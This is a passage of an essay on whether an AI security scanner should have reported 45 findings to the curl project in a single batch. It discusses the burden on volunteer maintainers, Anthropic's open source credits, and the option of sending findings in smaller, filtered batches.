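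There is good reason to accept a single large scan, because the alternative may be several strangers reporting the same 45 problems over several months. The scan's findings all come in one format from one sender, and once curl has posted them publicly, other researchers can see that it already knows about them.

However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the update. Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, doubted that open source projects could cope with all the reports, because they have so little money. His newsletter also included a Bluesky post in which Jacob Aron summed up Anthropic's answer to the problem it had created as "work harder I guess". Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for open source security, but the credits pay for time on its models, and most of the remaining work needs people.

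The complaint is strongest for minor bugs. An attacker has no use for a flaw that appears only when a program combines options that nobody uses together, so the argument that attackers could also find it doesn't justify making a volunteer assess it this month. The September flaw was more serious because a malicious server could use it against ordinary uploads, and an attacker with a good enough model might have found it first.

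Anthropic could keep most of the benefit by sending fewer findings at once. If OSS Scanner had sent curl only the finding it rated medium in November, and held back the rest or marked them as ordinary bugs, the maintainers would have had one claimed vulnerability to assess instead of 45. They would have learned of four low-severity vulnerabilities later, or not at all. That seems a good trade-off for a project as busy as curl, provided the scanner's ratings are reliable enough to avoid holding back a serious flaw. A project with plenty of paid engineers might prefer the whole list.

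Stenberg joined willingly and is glad to have the bugs fixed, but he wrote that curl could reasonably reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.
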